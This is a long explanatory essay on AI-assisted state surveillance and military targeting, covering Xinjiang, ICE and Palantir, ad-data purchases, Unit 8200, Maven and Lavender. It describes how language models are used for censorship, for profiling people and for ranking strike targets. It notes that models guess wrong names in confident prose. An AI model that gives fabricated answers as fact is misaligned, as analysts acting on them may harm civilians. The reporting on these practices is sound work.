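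In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. In 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang. Most of the listed detainees whom the platform had flagged were held for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

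The harm came from what the authorities set the software to flag and from their decision to detain people for it. More accurate software would not have spared those people. A man detained for using WhatsApp usually had used it, so the flag was correct by the system's own standard.

The Chinese government says its systems target terrorists precisely, and in March 2019 it claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 of them in Xinjiang since 2014. The platform flagged almost twice that many people in one week. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to cover "abnormal" beards and some names for babies. China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the platform, did not answer Human Rights Watch's questions.

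### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

Software of that generation worked best with structured records such as identity numbers and checkpoint scans. Language models can also read what people write. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by ASPI, an Australian think tank partly funded by the country's government, describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses these models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. According to CNN, the report covers systems that predict public demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods.

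TechCrunch described one such system in March 2025, after a researcher found its data on an unsecured server. The files contained 133,000 examples of text for a language model to classify. The model's instructions gave the highest priority to politics, social life and the military, and the examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Unlike a keyword filter, a language model can recognise the subject of a complaint that avoids the forbidden words. The files did not show who had built the system. The Chinese embassy told TechCrunch that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders" and that China took ethical AI seriously.

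Some officials have also asked American chatbots for help. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of movements by Uyghurs, the largest Muslim group in Xinjiang. OpenAI had no evidence that anyone had built the system.

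Chinese chatbots also censor. ASPI tested Chinese models with 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems, according to its summary of *The party’s AI*. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) argues that this changes the nature of censorship, because a model can give people the party's version of events, not just delete other versions. Fergus Ryan, an ASPI analyst, makes a similar case in Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

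All this is good evidence of what Chinese agencies want and have begun to use, but weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A supplier selling protest predictions has a reason to exaggerate, and no outsider has compared its predictions with the protests that took place.

### American immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, relies heavily on software from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir has run the agency's case management system, which also holds data on US citizens, since 2014, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Under a newer $30 million contract, the company is building ImmigrationOS. The platform is meant to help ICE choose and find people to deport, track those who leave voluntarily and organise removals, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir Awarded $30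 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform for ICE*.

Fortune (2026) reports that a Palantir app called ELITE takes in data from Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other government databases. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the app shows potential targets on a map, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for their current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could live. The score covers only the address, not whether the person may lawfully be deported or who else lives there.

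The best documented harm so far is the spread of data that ICE had no right to hold. In December 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed Medicaid officials to give ICE some details about immigrants without lawful status, such as their addresses and dates of birth. In January the officials sent much more, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes the attempts to get it back:

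- ICE was supposed to delete the file, and in late May the judge paused the data sharing.
- Medicaid officials then sent ICE the same file again by mistake.
- ICE deleted the second copy, searched more widely a day later and found that half a dozen users still had the January one.
- ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, over a Microsoft Teams chat.

An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to promise that every copy was gone, but said nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement. Palantir says it purged the data on government instructions, that its customers control their own data and that it does not use the data for its own purposes. The Justice Department has asked the judge to let ICE receive data on more groups of immigrants.

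Language models have a smaller documented role. ICE uses Palantir software with language models to summarise and translate tips from the public, according to an official inventory that Wired reported on in January 2026. Techdirt's *locate x* describes a leaked list of the agency's other tools, which includes face recognition apps, phone location data and software for approaching people online under a false identity.

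### Screening what visa holders write

The State Department has used AI to review visa holders' posts under "Catch and Revoke", and in June 2025 it told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public. That August it said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas, about 4,000 because the holders had broken the law and 200 to 300 for alleged support for terrorism. It did not disclose how many of those cases began with a flag from software.

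A trial in Boston in July 2025 showed that people did much of the work. A senior official of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists critics of Israel. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people and sent the reports to their superiors. In September the judge ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian views.

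Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student, spent more than six weeks in detention after co-writing an article in her university's newspaper. The Washington Post reported that an internal State Department memo had found no evidence linking her to terrorism or antisemitism. No public record shows that AI selected her. The government says that a visa is a privilege that it may withdraw from people who support terrorists.

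### From an advertisement to a government file

American agencies also buy data that the advertising industry collected for its own purposes. Much of it comes from real-time bidding, the automatic auctions that decide which advertisement appears in an app or on a website. EFF, a digital rights group, explains how the data leaks:

1. Someone opens an app, and the app asks an advertising company to fill an empty space.
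2. The company sends a "bid request" to thousands of possible advertisers. This can include the phone's exact coordinates and its advertising ID, a number that Apple or Google assigns to each device.
3. The highest bidder shows its advertisement, but every company that received the request can keep the data.
4. A data broker that poses as an advertiser, or has an arrangement with one, stores the requests and sells them.

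Brokers also pay some developers to put tracking code into their apps. The advertising ID links the records. If the same ID appears at a clinic on Tuesday morning and at one house every night, the owner's name is rarely hard to find. Techdirt's *Docs Expose CBP’s Use Of Ad Data To Track People’s Movements* notes that investigators can draw a boundary on a map, see every phone that was inside it during a given period and then follow those phones elsewhere.

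Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, used purchased location data in a trial from 2019 to 2021. A CBP document published in 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* is the first official acknowledgement that some of that data came from advertising auctions. In 2025 ICE bought Webloc, a tool for searching the locations of millions of phones. The FBI told the Senate in March 2026 that it still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

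The Federal Trade Commission found that one data broker, Mobilewalla, had collected data on more than a billion people, an estimated 60 per cent of it from ad auctions. Thousands of apps, including Tinder and Candy Crush, appeared in data leaked from another broker, Gravy Analytics, and several of the developers said they had never heard of the company. Phone owners therefore can't avoid the trade by choosing careful developers, but switching off the advertising ID helps. In 2021 Apple made apps ask permission to use the ID, and 96 per cent of American users refused.

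These purchases are the clearest case of data passing from the attention market to the state. Advertisers had already paid for the collection, so the state did not have to build sensors or order a company to cooperate. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models could become a powerful tool for monitoring Americans. That prospect was also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

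### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a judge's warrant to conduct a search. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for records they give to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter* (2018), a case about a suspect's phone-mast records, and again in *Chatrie* (29 June 2026).

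In *Chatrie*, police used a warrant to make Google search its records for phones within 150 metres of a Virginia credit union around the time of a robbery. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining even two hours of a person's location history is a search, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The government had argued that Okello Chatrie chose to turn on Google's tracking. The majority replied that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so accepting an app's terms does not give up a constitutional right. The court did not decide whether such a warrant can be valid.

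Both rulings dealt with records that the state had forced a company to hand over. Neither decided whether an agency may buy similar records from a broker, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out. *Chatrie* supports arguments on both sides. The majority found a reasonable expectation of privacy in the location records themselves, and selling them doesn't obviously remove it. But the majority also wrote that police intrude on this interest "when they demand the information", and an agency that buys records doesn't demand them. The agency can also argue that any advertiser could have obtained the same data.

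Other rules cover only parts of the trade. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, according to Techdirt's *location data*, but the commission regulates phone companies, not weather apps. In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its government from buying sensitive data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get. A federal bill to do the same, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but failed to pass the Senate.

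Two newer bills would restrict such purchases and change Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, including what Americans write to those foreigners. It expired in June 2026 because Congress could not agree on terms, but some collection will continue for months. Guariglia (2026) objects to a push in November to renew it as part of unrelated legislation, in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*.

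The public knows more about commercial data purchases by US intelligence agencies than about those by federal law enforcement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on commercial data in September 2026, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) calls on Congress to require the same reporting from federal law enforcement.

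### Israel's archive of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, has long been able to intercept Palestinian phone networks, but it lacked room to store the calls. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that in 2022 the unit began storing a vast archive of calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Staff described the project's goal as "a million calls an hour".

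Leaked documents showed that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. A thousand people each listening for 160 hours a month would need about a century to hear that much, so an archive of this size is useful only if software searches it. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. According to the Guardian, another of the unit's systems gave a risk rating to text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank.

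The same three outlets reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also trained its own language model. Commercial models worked well enough on formal written Arabic but poorly on the spoken dialects in intercepted conversations, so the unit collected about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from private calls and messages. It wanted a chatbot that could answer analysts' questions about the people it monitors. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the outlets could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

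Sources in the unit told the Guardian that the archive helped them find material for blackmail, and grounds for arresting people in the West Bank when they had no good reason to. Because the archive covers everyone, an officer can choose a person first and look for an offence afterwards. The sources also said that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and no public record links a particular arrest to a stored call.

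The Israeli army said it works with companies under legally supervised agreements, and later said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft first said it had no information about what the unit stored, then commissioned an outside review. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the army's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry, citing its rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other Israeli defence contracts, including cybersecurity work.

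Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's files, so it did not confirm what the archive contained. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of the Netherlands by the time Microsoft acted. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

### Silence, wrongful arrests and solved crimes

Fear of surveillance may stop people from speaking, reading or meeting others, and this harm doesn't appear in arrest records. Jonathon Penney measured one form of it in *Chilling Effects* (2016). After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs fell by about a fifth or more. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects didn't fall comparably, so a general decline in reading is an unlikely explanation.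 The study covers only Wikipedia, so it can't show whether people looked for the same information elsewhere.

At the Boston trial, non-citizen academics testified that they had cancelled travel and held back from writing or protesting after the arrests of students. They were reacting to arrests and deportation threats as well as to monitoring, so their testimony doesn't show how much of this was due to the software. In health care, the states suing over Medicaid data told the court that each new violation makes it harder to assure patients that their records are confidential.

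Evidence on tracking protesters is weaker. In a speech reproduced on GovInfo, a senator supporting one of the two bills in Congress said that the Department of Homeland Security had "reportedly" used purchased data to follow protesters in real time, but provided no documents.

Wrongful arrests after face matches are some of the clearest individual errors. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a face match without other evidence connecting them to the crime. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his family in 2020 over stolen watches, won a $300,000 settlement in 2024. The city also agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

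The same kinds of tools also solve crimes. In *Chatrie*, Google's records gave police three names. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, one man's phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards. He pleaded guilty. Searching around a known crime at one place and time leaves investigators far fewer innocent people to rule out than searching a whole population for future offenders.

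Evidence that mass collection prevents attacks is much weaker, though secrecy makes it hard to judge. Unit 8200 had begun moving calls to the cloud by 2022 but still failed to warn of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023. The archive may have helped stop other attacks, but this failure shows that an agency can store a huge number of conversations and still disastrously misread its enemy.

The most careful public assessment comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog whose members could read classified case files. In 2014 it reviewed the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But it found about 30 cases in which surveillance under Section 702, which lets agencies monitor particular foreigners, had first alerted the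 government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In April 2026, Brad Knott, a Republican congressman, called the surveillance law "undeniably useful" against foreign attacks but warned that without adequate checks it would lead to violations of Americans' rights (Michigan Public, 2026).

No comparable public review exists for ELITE, the Xinjiang platform or the Israeli archive. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with too few members to open new investigations.

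## How software proposes targets

Armed forces choose targets using the same kinds of records that police and border agencies search, such as phone locations, intercepted calls and camera footage. They keep most details of their software secret, but public accounts describe the same main steps from collecting sensor data to carrying out a strike. Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse.

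1. Image-recognition software detects the lorry, draws a box around it on an analyst's screen and labels it.
2. The system merges the video with other data about the same place, such as a satellite photograph, a radar signal or the location of a phone.
3. Tracking software follows the lorry or the phone for days and records where it stops and where it spends the night.
4. A model scores how closely this pattern resembles the patterns of known military vehicles or fighters.
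5. An analyst, often prompted by the software, proposes the lorry for attack, which is called target nomination. Officers then remove unlawful targets and rank the rest.
6. The software compares the aircraft, drones and guns within reach and suggests which should attack, and with what weapon.

A radar station stays in place and looks like little else, so software can propose it as a target with hardly any tracking or scoring, while a person in a crowded city requires a lot of both.

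An early mistake affects every later step. If the software links the wrong man's phone to the lorry, it will track him, score him and suggest a weapon against him, even if each of those steps works perfectly.

### From advice to autonomous weapons

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) divides military AI into two main categories. Decision-support systems gather data and recommend targets or actions to a human commander. Automated weapons can select or attack targets by themselves, and some are much older than modern AI. Nineteenth-century naval mines exploded on contact, and air-defence systems such as the American Patriot have long had fully automatic modes.

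Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fall between these categories. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone nears its target. Both sides therefore use terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack. Other drones can search for a target after losing the link, in which case software chooses the target.

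The table lists systems ranging from those that give advice to those that act autonomously. It includes the American Maven Smart System and two Israeli systems: Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people.

| System | What the software does | What a person is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel and Lavender | Points analysts to buildings or people | Identify the target and approve the strike |
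| Maven Smart System | Detects objects, ranks targets and suggests a weapon | Confirm the target and order the strike |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Steers the last stretch to a marked target | Choose the target |
| Drone that searches for targets | Finds a target, chooses it and hits it | Launch the drone and set the search area |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Detects incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them | Switch the mode on and supervise |

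A decision-support system can come close to an automated weapon without any change to its code if its users approve whatever it suggests. One American officer described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The quotation comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

### Project Maven

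The US military turned to AI because it had more video than its people could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and nobody reviewed the footage. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

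In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), called for software to detect and classify objects and alert analysts to them. Staff and contractors first labelled objects in existing footage, and models learned from these examples to find similar objects in new footage.

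Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, began with 38 classes of object for the software to detect and hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

Kraus writes that special forces in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it. It later helped at times, and during one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere.

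Correctly detecting a vehicle does little to establish whether the people inside are fighters. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that American analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the survivor told NPR that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

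Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Its employees protested when they learned of this in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms were still used in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then had another company maintain them until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

Palantir, which also supplies US immigration enforcement, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. It puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Cukor told an interviewer that analysts had previously spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

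A user can click on a detected object and compare nearby aircraft or other forces by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed this system through exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. A team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison is about efficiency, and Probasco gives no figure for how many of the team's choices were correct. Soldiers did notice that one algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. The army's leaders hope that a unit will one day choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour.

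In 2022 the corps began using Maven to help Ukraine. It sent the Ukrainians targets but called them "points of interest", a term meant to avoid the impression that the United States was fighting Russia directly. It shared 70 targets on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

Use of the system has since spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a May 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

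### Language models and the attack on Iran

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude became the language model inside Maven. Users can question it in plain language, and it can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by importance. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

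An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times faster. This fits the rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day that Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports from an extract of her book (100 × 10 × 5 = 5,000). These are insiders' estimates of what the system can do, and nobody has published the measurements behind them.

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to CSIS, that is ten times what was possible before Maven. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. If the estimate of 5,000 is right, the software could have proposed many more targets than the military attacked. In that case, the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the software's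 speed did.

The first day's total also doesn't show how many targets the software found. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priorities. Planners may already have had many of the other targets on file, since air-defence sites and bases seldom move. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, also says the system recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

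Proposing targets faster does not correct outdated data. According to a preliminary military assessment that Klare describes, US maps did not show that a former military building in Minab had become a school, which an American missile then hit. A model that ranks targets using such a map will also rank the school as a target.

Language models also make their own errors, such as guessing when they don't know a fact. When the systems Wen and Li tested failed to pick the right name from their search results, they usually gave a wrong name instead of none. If an analyst asks who uses a warehouse and the files don't say, a model that tends to guess may name an armed group, in the same confident prose it uses for true statements. A model asked to describe a drone picture might also misread it.

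Wen and Li's tests were not military, and the Pentagon is replacing Claude after a dispute over contract limits. Results for today's public models are therefore only a rough guide to what military users will have.

### Gospel and Lavender

While Maven's developers started with objects in pictures, Israel's Lavender uses data about people, including their phone contacts and membership of chat groups, to estimate who belongs to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with Local Call based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war.

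The officers said that Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for people with similar records. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes features that could raise a person's rating in a system of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

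Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this is a form of "positive unlabeled learning", in which analysts label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the model finds what distinguishes the labelled group. Ordinary training would also use labelled examples of civilians, but an army may be unable to do this because it seldom has a list of people it knows to be harmless. Since the unlabelled group includes undiscovered militants as well as civilians, the army can't easily tell which of the model's new suspects are mistakes.

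Whom the software flags also depends on the labels in its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model that learns from civil defence workers' phone records will flag other people with similar calling patterns.

At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to the sources. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name, the sources said. People typically marked by mistake included police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

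If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be much higher. The size of the list changed with the cut-off, and the largest lists probably contained a larger share of errors than the sample did. The check tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza as well as fighting Israel, so a policeman may have counted as a correct match.

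Other software then located the people on the list. A tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man on the list entered his family home, the sources said. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function. It also warned that phone location is too imprecise to show that a particular person is in a particular building, especially in a war where people lose, lend and swap phones.

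The sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save expensive weapons. One source said it did not strike junior suspects who lived in high-rise buildings, because that would have taken a more precise and expensive bomb. The Israeli military replied that it chooses munitions for each target and that the "clear majority" of those it used were precision-guided.

Gospel suggests buildings and other structures as targets. In 2023, +972 and Local Call reported that it could generate targets "almost automatically" (extract in Longreads, 2023). Their report relied on seven current and former intelligence officials, according to Common Dreams. In a statement quoted by Northeast Herald, the army once described Gospel as a way "to produce targets at a fast pace" and said the aim was for the machine's recommendation to match a person's own identification.

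### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) rejects the claim that Gospel or Lavender selects targets, in a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research, and Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence. It says an analyst must examine each case independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. It also says Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack.

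In a reply published by the Guardian, the Israeli military said that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in 2021. According to +972 Magazine, he also said that the unit ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

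The evidence that Unit 8200 built software to score people is strong because it includes the unit's own account. The evidence on how officers used the scores in Gaza is weaker. It is mainly consistent but anonymous testimony, which has to be weighed against official rules on what officers should do. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military says the tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. The military has published no figures that would let outsiders check this.

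### Why demand for targets lowers the cut-off

Suppose an army uses software to score 1 million people, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are not. With a strict cut-off, the software lists 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. With a looser one, it lists 95 per cent of the fighters and 3 per cent of everyone else.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 27,000 | 28,500 |
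| Others on the list | 9,700 | 29,100 |
| Total | 36,700 | 57,600 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 26% | 51% |

Most of the damage comes from the 20,900 names that the looser cut-off adds to the list. Only 1,500 of them belong to fighters, so 93 per cent are wrong. The strict list already contains nearly all the fighters, so few are left among people with lower scores.

In this example, a list with 27,000 fighters could include only 3,000 other people if it were to match the 10 per cent error rate that +972 Magazine's sources described. The system could wrongly list only about 3 in every 1,000 non-fighters, compared with 10 in 1,000 under the strict cut-off.

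An army under pressure to find more targets can recruit informants, intercept more calls or watch suspects for longer, but all of these take time. Lowering the software's cut-off produces thousands of names at once. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that commanders shouted at his team to bring more targets, and that on days without enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

Fast strikes add to the pressure because they use up the names at the top of the list. Commanders notice immediately when the list runs short but can't tell how many of the new names are wrong. The officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began listing police officers and civil defence workers.

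*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a score could make targeting more transparent because it shows analysts the model's confidence. But unless that confidence is near 100 per cent, RUSI wants other evidence, such as phone signals or informants' reports, to confirm the person's identity. Analysts who do this carefully could remove many of the wrong names from either list, though the looser cut-off produces three times as many wrong names.

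## What human approval adds, and what happened to civilians

The American and Israeli militaries say that people, not software, decide whom to attack. How many of the software's mistakes those people catch depends on whether they have information from another source, time to study it, the authority to refuse, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

Suppose software proposes 100 houses as targets and 20 of them are mistakes. An officer who sees only the evidence the software used will find those 20 about as convincing as the other 80, however long he looks. If he also has recent video that exposes 15 of the mistakes, he can remove them.

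### What reviewers have had to work with

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that before approving a strike, they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 231 officers a month.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing The Washington Post, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. A quick final look could be reasonable if an analyst had already examined the evidence independently. The Israeli military says its rules require this, but +972's sources said officers could skip that step. Records of review times would settle whether the early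 reports were right, but the army has not published any.

Formal authority to reject a machine's recommendations means little if an organisation expects its staff to agree with them. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports that the automated identification had failed, but that established practice also favoured the automatic settings. In Gaza, the officer whose commanders shouted for more targets had an obvious reason not to reject many.

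Officers get the least feedback on strikes that are secret. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Its earlier estimates were far below outside counts. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars found American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while the command admitted to two. An officer who relied on the official count would conclude that mistakes were very rare.

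Official reviews sometimes find serious harm. In a report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The report became public in August 2026, too late to help those choosing targets in that campaign.

### Experiments on trusting and distrusting machines

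People show automation bias when they accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and algorithm aversion when they reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong. People who knew least about AI changed about 20 per cent of their answers after its advice. The figure peaked at 25 per cent among people with middling knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. But some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figures don't measure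 how often the advice misled people.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

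The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate their distrust. The total of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 that the design would produce if it included every easy round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). In many of those rounds the AI would have confirmed the cadet's answer, and a cadet who sensibly kept it would count as rejecting advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in the practice rounds, this would explain about 200 of the 229 "rejections".

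The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training caused it, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this good judgement, and it would be if the description were reliable. But the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others, so a supplier's exaggerated claims might have the same effect.

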